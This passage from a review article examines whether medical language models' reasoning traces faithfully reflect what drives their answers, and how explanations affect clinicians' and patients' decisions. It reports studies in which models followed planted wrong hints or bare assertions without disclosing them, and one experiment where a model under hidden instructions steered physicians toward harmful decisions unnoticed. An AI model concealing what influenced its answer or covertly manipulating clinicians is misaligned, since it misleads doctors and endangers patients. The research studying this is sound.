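| Trace mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as their main measure of how disconnected the traces are from the evidence, but most of those unchanged answers were reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, both judged that the original answer still held or that the case was ambiguous.

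The 72.9% includes both traces that should have mentioned the edit and traces that had no need to. A doctor explaining which nerve a fracture has damaged need not mention that the patient is 75 rather than 40, but writing about acute mountain sickness when the question says chronic is a plain error. The figure changed little, to 74.3%, when the researchers had a language model judge the meaning of each trace instead of searching for the new words.

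When an edit was followed by a changed answer, the trace mentioned the edit in only about 15% of cases (2.9 out of 19.5). The researchers ran the models without randomness, so the edit was almost certainly what changed the answer. The share is about the same without Meditron-7B, a weak medical model whose answers changed far more often than the others'. Sometimes the new wording may have been enough to change an answer that was already close. But a doctor who read one of these traces would usually not learn which fact had changed the answer.

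The clinicians reviewed 75 edits that had changed the model's answer and agreed that 10 of the new answers could have harmed a patient. In one, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to rate a case that looked like sepsis as non-urgent instead of urgent.

### Do explanations mention a misleading hint?

The hint tests give stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researchers know what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning with the answer:

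| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

A hint this blunt resembles an instruction, so it is not surprising that the models followed it. The explanations are more worrying, since those from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini supported the wrong option without mentioning the hint. The search for mentions used phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed a sentence such as "the question gives B as the answer". The researchers therefore treat the rates in the last column as minimums.

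Claude was as likely to follow a hint when it mentioned the hint as when it did not. It never mentioned a hint that pointed to the right answer. Claude may have mentioned hints mainly when they conflicted with its own reading of the case, but the study did not test this. Such mentions would be useful to a doctor.

The researchers also gave the models three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, much as Turpin and colleagues had done with older models. The 2025 models wrongly picked B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of their explanations mentioned the pattern, but this omission does not suggest unfaithfulness, because the pattern had little or no effect on their answers.

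Less direct hints also go unmentioned. *MedOmni-45°*, by Ji, Guo and colleagues, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,804 medical questions with seven types of misleading hint, such as a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline or an earlier answer attributed to the model. When a model switched its answer to the hinted option, another language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged hints in up to 84% of these cases, and GPT-4o in 20% to 30%.

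Models were least likely to acknowledge the supposed earlier answer and hints built into the structure of the question, doing so less than 10% of the time on average. But models rarely switched answers when given the supposed earlier answer, and some of those switches were probably due to chance, as in Young's experiments.

Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to score lower on safety, which combines acknowledging hints with resisting them. The correlation was −0.53 across seven models, whose accuracy ranged only from 78% to 83%. With so few models, this correlation could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and honest explanations.

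### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

A misleading statement in a patient's record may be a false finding or just someone's opinion. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two on 8,627 questions. They added one sentence to each question, either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4, whose trace is hidden, and two open models. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they also checked whether the model's final response mentioned the added sentence:

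| Model | Chose the wrong option: made-up claim | Chose the wrong option: bare assertion | Response mentioned the made-up claim | Response mentioned the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the made-up claim, and mentioned it less often in their responses. As in Young's experiments, the two open models mentioned the added sentence far more often in their traces (81% to 98% of the time) than in their responses.

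These rates cover all responses, including those in which the model resisted the added sentence. A response that repeats a claim in order to reject it counts as a mention. Among responses that did not mention the added sentence, 61% to 88% chose the wrong option when the sentence was a bare assertion, compared with only 2% to 15% when it was a made-up claim. This suggests that models usually adopted the assertions they did not mention but ignored the made-up claims they did not mention.

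The referring doctor's "?PE" in the invented case of the woman with a lung clot is closer to an opinion than to a finding, so these results suggest that a model could easily adopt it without mentioning it in the reasoning trace. A bare assertion also raised GPT-5.4's chance of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. A doctor's suspicion in a referral letter would presumably count as coming from an authority.

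Linzmayer and Elhadad then tested whether a second language model could identify the answers that the added sentence had swayed, using either the trace or the final response. The second model had a 5% false-alarm rate on unaffected answers. It caught 46% of the swayed answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, or 78% after the researchers told it what to look for, and at most 32% from final responses. The 78% is probably optimistic because the researchers wrote the guidance after studying the same data. But the gap between traces and final responses suggests that hospitals lose a useful check when a provider hides the trace.

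### Do good ratings mean faithful explanations?

Afolabi and colleagues also had each of the three commercial models write short replies to 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 highest for medical accuracy, with an average of 4.0, compared with 3.7 for Claude and 3.5 for Gemini, and considered its replies the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters saw less difference, trusting ChatGPT-5 (4.0) and Claude (3.9) almost equally. They found Gemini's replies the easiest to understand, though the physicians rated them the least complete. The ChatGPT-5 replies that the physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

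The physicians saw only the question and the reply, so they were judging plausibility and medical soundness, although the study presents their ratings as measures of faithfulness. ChatGPT-5 got the best ratings and never mentioned the misleading hints, while Claude got lower ratings and mentioned half of them. The two experiments used different questions, so this does not show that better-rated models are less likely to mention hints, but a good rating did not guarantee that a model would mention them.

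### Does the trace influence the answer?

To test whether models use their reasoning traces, Xu and colleagues cut a trace in half, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence, then had the model continue from the altered text. Accuracy changed little, moving by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, and the largest fall was 4.1 points. The nine open models without special training in reasoning did about as well when they answered without a trace, which fits the results of Wu and colleagues on clinical text.

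Xu and colleagues call such traces "decorative", meaning that the traces do not drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, because a trace can be decorative without misdescribing how the model reached its answer. A decorative trace may still help a doctor check that answer.

Even the weaker charge goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The models still had the full question, so they could detect the damage and work out the answer again. Much of the damage was also medically irrelevant. One inserted sentence was a reminder about the order of arithmetic operations, and altering a number matters little in a trace that depends on symptoms. Accuracy can also stay about the same while individual answers change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

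Linzmayer and Elhadad found that a reasoning trace can lead a model to a wrong answer even after the misleading sentence that influenced it is removed from the question. They chose 40 traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B had followed the misleading sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong option had to come from the trace.

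The probability of the wrong option typically reached 50% about a third of the way through traces written after a made-up claim, but only about 70% of the way through those written after a bare assertion. A made-up claim seems to shape the argument from early on, while a false assertion seems to affect it closer to the conclusion. The researchers did not run the same test on ordinary traces, so the later rise may just reflect when this model normally settles on an answer.

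The two studies are compatible. A model can still reach its usual answer after random damage to its trace, but the traces in the second study already supported a different answer. A medical trace can therefore influence the answer even if the model does not need it to reach the usual one. The second result comes from one small model and only from traces that ended in the wrong answer, so it does not show how often traces have this influence.

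### Explanations of medical images

A model may describe an X-ray in its explanation even though it based its answer on the wording of the question. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that a medical language model given only the questions scored 55%, higher than two of the eight systems that also received the X-rays. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the eight systems scored 50% to 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%. If a system answers without using the X-ray, an explanation that relies on what the X-ray shows is unfaithful, even if it describes the image accurately.

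In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about chest X-rays. They planted cues in the text or the image, such as an invented opinion from a radiologist or a box drawn on the X-ray, and scored how well the models' explanations attributed the answer to what had influenced it. The commercial models averaged 25.0% and the open models 1.4%, although some of the open models answered as accurately as the commercial ones.

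Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. Some explanations acknowledged a cue without being properly based on the evidence. An automatic evaluator scored the explanations, and four radiologists checked the scoring. Its scores agreed well with the radiologists' on attribution, but poorly on whether an explanation's tone conveyed the right level of confidence.

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their written reasoning about an image or just follow any text they receive. They asked two small open models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, questions about X-rays and other scans. After a model wrote its reasoning, another language model changed one clinical detail, such as the side of the body or whether a mass was present, and worked out which answer the edited reasoning implied.

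Bhowal and colleagues then returned the edited text to the model in several ways. In one version, it took the place of the model's own reasoning, and the model had to answer at once. In the others, it appeared in the prompt with a label that gave its source. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the edited text implied:

| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
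|---|---|---|
| In place of its own reasoning | 74% | 62% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33% | 56% |
| As "evidence", without that instruction | 34% | 47% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24% | 46% |
| As a medical student's note | 24% | 43% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16% | 46% |

MedGemma and LLaVA-Med both followed the edited text most often when it replaced their own reasoning and had no label. They followed it less often when it was labelled as a radiologist's or came with an instruction to trust it, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to authority. Deference played some part in MedGemma, which followed the text 9 percentage points more often when told to trust it. The same instruction made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med. Rewording the reasoning without changing its medical content rarely changed the answer, so the models were responding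 to the clinical detail.

The test by Bhowal and colleagues makes it much easier for the trace to affect the answer, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Xu and colleagues' finding that damaged traces hardly matter. Each edit supported a specific alternative answer, and the model could not reason any further before answering. The traces were also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the trace says that it appears enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" amounts to changing the answer. The test therefore shows that the models use a conclusion already written in the trace, but it is weaker evidence of whether they follow an argument over several steps.

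The results for different types of detail support this interpretation. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med followed 86% of edits to whether a finding was present, which often decides a yes-or-no question, but only 17% of edits that swapped left and right. MedGemma followed 74% and 47%, respectively. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but a system that writes one side in its reasoning and assumes the other in its answer could contribute to treatment on the wrong side of the body.

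Even these results do not show how the models produced their original reasoning. A model might write that the heart looks enlarged because the question suggested it, without relying on the X-ray, and then base its answer on that sentence. Both models followed the edited text slightly or moderately more often when the image was removed, so the image did limit the text's influence somewhat.

### Do the results apply to risk prediction and newer models?

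None of these tests asked a model for a patient's risk, and an exam answer is a crude measure of influence. Suppose a model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 90%, and removing the swollen calf from the case lowers it to 60%. Embolism is still the most probable option, so the exam answer would not change, but a doctor using the model to predict risk would see a drop of 30 percentage points. Only 10% to 23% of the removals changed the answer, which may greatly understate how much the cited facts affect a predicted probability.

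This may partly explain why the test in *TRIAGE* gave a more favourable result. *TRIAGE* measured changes in predicted risk and erased much of the cited evidence at once, so other clues were less able to make up for what was missing. It also trained its model to list the evidence for both outcomes. It is unclear how much each difference contributed.

Exam questions can also make models look less responsive to changes in a case than they would be with patients. The questions are public, so a model may have memorized the answers in training and could repeat them even when the patient's age is changed or the severity is reversed. It can't have memorized the answer for a new patient, though it may still default to a familiar diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues found no version of the test by Afolabi and colleagues that covers free-text answers or patients followed over time.

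The hint results seem more likely to carry over, because real records are full of other people's conclusions, including wrong diagnoses that staff have copied from one note to the next. But the rates will differ, because the hint in an exam test is always wrong and the model should ignore it, whereas a referring doctor's suspicion is often right and a good model should usually raise its estimate. The explanation should then mention the suspicion, so that the doctor reading it does not count the same opinion twice.

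The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, and most of the others date from 2024 or 2025. Some weaknesses have already faded, such as the tendency to copy the position of earlier answers. GPT-5.4 was the hardest to mislead of the three models that Linzmayer and Elhadad tested, but its final responses mentioned the bare assertion in only 13% of cases, compared with 27% for the much smaller DeepSeek model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to assume that stronger models will disclose more of what influences them.

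Because providers hide the traces of the leading commercial models, outside researchers can mainly test how changing the input affects the output. A hospital could do this with its own records by deleting phrases such as "?PE" from a sample of referral letters, running the model several times on both versions, and comparing the predicted risks and stated reasons. The variation between runs on the unchanged letters would show how much of the difference is chance.

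## How do stated reasons affect the decisions of clinicians and patients?

A useful explanation of a model's diagnosis would make clinicians and patients more likely to accept the diagnosis when it is correct and less likely to accept it when it is wrong. In experiments, some explanations have increased acceptance of correct diagnoses. There is much less evidence that explanations help people reject wrong ones, and some have made lay people more likely to accept correct and wrong diagnoses alike.

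### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Researchers speak of appropriate reliance when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor accepts 64 of the right diagnoses and 8 of the wrong ones:

| | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts | 64 (appropriate) | 8 (over-reliance) |
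| Doctor rejects | 16 (under-reliance) | 12 (appropriate) |

If the doctor always finds the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, 76 patients get the right diagnosis (64 accepted and 12 corrected). Suppose the model then adds a persuasive explanation each time, and the doctor accepts 76 of its 80 right diagnoses and 16 of its 20 wrong ones. The total rises to 80 (76 accepted and 4 corrected), although the doctor now accepts twice as many wrong diagnoses. With a model that was right only half the time, the same change in acceptance rates would lower the total from 70 to about 58. Higher average accuracy therefore does not show that an explanation helped the doctor tell right advice from wrong.

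### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared explanation formats in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, which consisted of a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without help. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

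- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which lists five possible conditions in order of likelihood with a short justification for each
- step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than the group shown the single diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group shown the list. The single-diagnosis and list groups scored 5.0 and 2.5 points higher than the unaided group, but these differences could be due to chance.

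The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place, so they could also measure how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model when it was right and when it was wrong. For the list, they counted only the first diagnosis:

| What GPT-4 got right | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Diagnosis only | 81% | 75% | 94% |
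| Explanation only | 25% | 63% | no such cases |
| Neither | 31% | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the list agreed with most of the wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering anything else, whereas a single line of reasoning leaves them free to look for alternatives when a step seems wrong. This could explain why doctors stayed within the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

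The researchers also conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors spot the model's errors. The table supports this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasons (30%) as when they saw almost no explanation (25% to 31%). They also agreed with right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step reasons were wrong (94%) than when they were right (91%). One would expect the opposite if they had checked the reasoning closely, although the two figures come from different cases.

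Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasons came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right in 65%. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences, step-by-step reasons still did better than the other formats. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage disappeared, with accuracy at 94% for step-by-step reasons, 96% for the list and 90% for the single diagnosis.

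The radiologists did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some who agreed with a wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own. Each format also had only four to seven cases with a wrong diagnosis.

None of the groups was as accurate as GPT-4 alone. The radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting GPT-4's correct diagnoses than they gained by correcting its wrong ones, so under-reliance was at least as much of a problem as over-reliance.

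### Skin conditions: lay people and primary care physicians

A dermatology experiment produced a less favourable result for written explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images with a neural network's prediction for each, and the researchers selected the images so that 10 of the predictions were right. Some participants saw only the prediction and the network's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

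The network's help changed the lay participants' accuracy, which was about 70% without it, by these amounts in percentage points:

| What participants saw | Network right | Network wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

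The language-model explanation helped most when the network was right and hurt most when it was wrong. It had the best overall result because the network was usually right, though the overall differences between formats could be due to chance. If these effects stayed the same, the explanation would lose its advantage over the bare prediction once the network's accuracy fell below about 58%. Accuracy could easily be that low for a patient with an unusual skin condition, without the patient knowing it.

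The explanations cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly more often than they cited invented clinical signs, which were rare. When the network mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Lay participants could see that this was true but could not judge how much it mattered. Explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor were also persuasive.

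In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition without being given options. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first diagnoses by about 26 percentage points, and the language-model explanation raised it by about 18. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that explanations made physicians less accurate.

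Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians, but the difficulty of the task could also explain this. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong prediction could rarely turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would appear unaffected. The researchers also found that 320 medical students given the same task relied on the network more than the physicians did. This supports their conclusion, but accuracy is still a poor measure of influence when it starts so low.

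Language-model explanations helped the physicians judge whether their own answers were correct. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any help. A physician who knows which answers are doubtful can refer those patients to a specialist, even if the explanation did not improve the diagnosis.

Differences between the two experiments could explain their results. The radiologists were specialists looking at scans, and the same model made the diagnosis and wrote the reasons. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V wrote justifications for a different network's predictions, much like the reports in DiagnoLLM. These justifications could not show how the network had reached its predictions, and GPT-4V justified wrong predictions as readily as right ones.

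### Does it help to decide first?

Xu and colleagues also had half of the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the network's prediction, while the other half saw the prediction first. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but seeing the prediction first generally increased the share of participants who were right only when the network was right. Among physicians, the increase was largest with language-model explanations, at 19 percentage points. This measure is crude because each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions and could have misdiagnosed those images without the network's influence.

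The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy more when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis. Deciding first probably weakens the influence of both right and wrong advice, so it makes most sense where the model is often wrong or where doctors are already good at the task.

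### Experiments on advice alone

Other recent experiments show how strongly a model can influence doctors, but they did not compare advice with and without reasons. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system was wrong if they could see what happened to their patients. Across two experiments, 223 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients one at a time. The AI system labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

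The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. On a scale from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, although the correct rating was 0 for both.

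Some physicians may have reported the treated patients' recovery rate, 70%, instead of how much difference the drug made. This would explain the high rating for the first group but not the gap between the two groups, whose recovery rates were the same. The physicians had no information about how the system worked or whether anyone had validated it, and no patient details except the label. An explanation might have given them something to question, or it might have made the labels more convincing.

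Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested deliberate manipulation. They asked 225 physicians who worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, to make a series of decisions about real, anonymized cases from their field. Each physician used the same language model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards the correct decisions and the other towards harmful ones.

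The harmful instructions raised the share of harmful decisions from 2% to 49% and lowered the share of correct ones from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the manipulative version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering. The 49% does not estimate how often ordinary assistants cause harm, because this model was instructed to mislead. The physicians conversed with the model, so they probably read arguments as well as recommendations, but the experiment cannot show how much the arguments affected their decisions.

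Training in the use of AI does not seem to keep physicians from being misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan whose participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Half could consult ordinary advice from GPT-4o, and the rest could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Among the 44 physicians in the trial, those offered the advice with errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

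*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomized study of 1,298 people, tested whether language models could help the public identify a condition and decide what to do about it. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that the models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using other sources. Participants often misunderstood the replies or left out information, and better reasons from the model would not help someone who left out the main symptom.

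### Why faithfulness matters when a doctor can check the facts

A doctor can use a reasoning trace as a list of points to consider and check each one, such as whether the patient's calf is swollen and whether recent surgery raises the risk of a clot. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether those points led the model to its answer. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons did better, although nobody had tested whether those reasons were faithful.

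Faithfulness starts to matter when the doctor also gives weight to the model's conclusion. In the invented case of the woman with a lung clot, "?PE" in the referral letter raised the model's estimate from 15% to 70%. A doctor who has read the same letter and puts the probability at 40% learns little from that increase, because it came mostly from the letter. The model's estimate would be a good reason to think again if it had come from the calf and pulse findings and the doctor had overlooked them. Going from 15% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 13. If the doctor mistook the increase for new evidence and multiplied the odds at 40% by the same factor, the result would be about 90%, which counts the referring doctor's opinion twice.

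Such an influence can come from the doctor using the model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, tested 21 versions of reasoning models with and without a clinician's input, which was sometimes expert and sometimes deliberately misleading. As the title indicates, the input could push the models either way. A doctor who types in a suspicion and gets it back with sound medical reasons may mistake the reply for an independent second opinion. Checking the reasons would not reveal that the suspicion had shaped the answer.

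Hidden influences also make it hard to know where a model's test results apply. If a hospital tests the embolism model only on patients with referral letters, good results may not carry over to walk-in patients without letters. A faithful explanation would show that the model relies on the letters, so the hospital could anticipate this problem. Otherwise, the hospital would have to test the model on walk-in patients to discover it.

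Checking facts can expose a false statement, but it can't reveal a decisive reason that the model left out. The physicians in the study by Barrit and colleagues knew enough to check the medical content, but the model gave harmful advice because of a hidden instruction, which a faithful explanation would have disclosed.

### Can a clinician review the basis of a recommendation?

In the United States, the regulation of decision-support software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work with ordinary medical information,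 and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

Some software is a device however well it explains its advice. Software that reads scans or photographs of the skin, as in the two explanation experiments, fails the first criterion. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because clinicians in a hurry are unlikely to have time for a proper review and tend to over-rely on automated advice. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives the example of software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis and sends an alert, which is what COMPOSER-LLM does.

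The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte describes the guidance as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review (*FDA loosens the reins*, 2026). For those products, the clinician's own review is a more important safeguard.

For that review, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. A reasoning trace provides none of this. The FDA also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including what is missing or unexpected. A trace can help with this, and so can an explanation that includes uncertainty. Experts improved with help from ConfiDx, which gives such explanations.

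The guidance adds that clinicians benefit from understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient", such as how the patient's data were matched to the criteria in a guideline. Software that does this matching can display the rule it actually used, and the record of a Bayesian calculation in MoBayes comes close to this. A reasoning trace looks similar, but the model may have reached its recommendation another way. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. Such a test could show that doctors understand a trace, but not that the trace is faithful. None of the recommendations for the fourth criterion includes a test of faithfulness.

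Whether a trace meets the criterion therefore depends on what counts as the basis. If the basis is the medical case for a recommendation, a clear trace can meet much of the aim, because a doctor with enough time can compare the cited findings with the patient's record and with guidelines. If the basis is whatever led the software to make the recommendation, the developer would have to show which information changes the recommendation, besides providing a trace.

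## Can prompting or training make stated reasons more faithful?

In the one study that compared prompts on medical questions, no prompt made explanations reliably more faithful. Most methods for training clinical reasoning reward correct answers or expert-sounding text and do not measure faithfulness. Training aimed at faithfulness has made models disclose planted hints much more often, including on medical questions, but has done little to make them disclose other kinds of influence.

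### Prompts, worked examples and instruction tuning

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Llama 3 on 20 questions from MedQA and 20 from BBQ, a set about social stereotypes. It used the faithfulness score of Matton and colleagues, which is 1 when an explanation cites facts in proportion to their influence on the answer.

The researchers varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and tried three alternatives to asking the model to think step by step. In the first, the model answered and then explained its answer. In the second, it wrote a trace before the answer, and the researchers evaluated the trace and the answer separately. In the third, the researchers replaced key facts with placeholders such as "[Location]". The model named the placeholders it needed, then answered with only those facts revealed.

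The table gives the faithfulness scores on MedQA, with accuracy in parentheses:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 0.17 (92%) | 0.22 (78%) | 0.29 (44%) |
| 3 worked examples | 0.21 (94%) | 0.15 (74%) | 0.14 (44%) |
| 10 worked examples | 0.21 (92%) | 0.15 (68%) | 0.28 (50%) |
| Explanation after the answer | 0.06 (79%) | 0.15 (70%) | 0.42 (41%) |
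| Trace and answer evaluated separately | 0.13 (84%) | 0.09 (71%) | 0.20 (50%) |
| Facts hidden until requested | 0.18 (86%) | 0.12 (61%) | 0.25 (45%) |

With only 20 questions, most of the 90% confidence intervals extend about 0.3 either side of the score, and 16 of the 18 include zero. The differences between prompts could therefore easily be due to chance. McMillan and colleagues conclude that hiding facts generally gives more faithful explanations than the other two alternatives, but both Llama models scored higher when they explained their answers afterwards. Hiding facts also lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy from 78% to 61%. This prompt scored no better than the ordinary one, although one would expect it to help because a fact that stays hidden cannot influence the answer.

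The researchers also report that more accurate models gave less faithful explanations. The scores in the first row follow that order, but with three worked examples the most accurate model had the highest score. On BBQ, scores without worked examples were much higher, at 0.61 to 0.68. The largest change there was GPT-4.1-mini's fall from 0.61 to 0.25 when the researchers evaluated the trace and answer separately, but even the intervals for those two scores overlap.

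Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests rather than merely continue text, raised the MedQA score from 0.08 to 0.22 for the larger Llama model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for the smaller one. The intervals around these scores also overlap heavily. McMillan and colleagues suggest that the tuned models may have scored higher because they followed instructions more consistently, not because their explanations were closer to what drove their answers. The untuned models wrote long, confusing explanations, which another language model had to interpret for the score, and their answers often changed sharply after small edits to the question.

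### Selecting explanations that led to right answers

Another approach is to generate several explanations and select among them. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with REVEAL, which predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will develop type 2 diabetes. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model generates ten predictions for each patient, each with an explanation. A smaller language model, the verifier, scores them from 0 to 1, and REVEAL takes the majority answer among the highest-scoring predictions.

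The researchers trained the verifier on five explained predictions for each past patient, labelling a prediction correct if it matched the patient's outcome, regardless of the reasons given. For a woman who later developed diabetes, an explanation that cites her rising blood sugar and one that mistakes her father's diabetes for her own would both count as correct if they predicted diabetes. The verifier might still learn to favour sound explanations if they are right more often, but it only selects among texts Llama has already written, so it cannot change how Llama produced them. Because the final prediction comes from a vote, no single explanation accounts for it.

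Chaturvedi and colleagues compared REVEAL with models that give no reasons, including HiTGNN, a neural network that represents the order of events in a patient's notes:

| System | Gives reasons | AUROC: private US hospital | AUROC: MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | Yes | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| REVEAL | Yes | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama 1B, trained on outcomes | No | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| HiTGNN | No | 0.72 | 0.67 |

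The verifier did not improve the ranking of patients, although REVEAL identified more of those who later developed diabetes (61% instead of 54% at the private hospital, and 36% instead of 27% on MIMIC-IV). It took about a minute per patient, compared with 0.2 seconds for the small trained Llama model.

The study describes REVEAL as preserving the language model's reasoning, but it evaluates the predictions, not whether the reasons are faithful. One of its checks gives reason to doubt that they are, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama model contradicted itself in justifying its predictions when the researchers gave it only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex. One response stated that women have a lower risk than men, and another stated the opposite.

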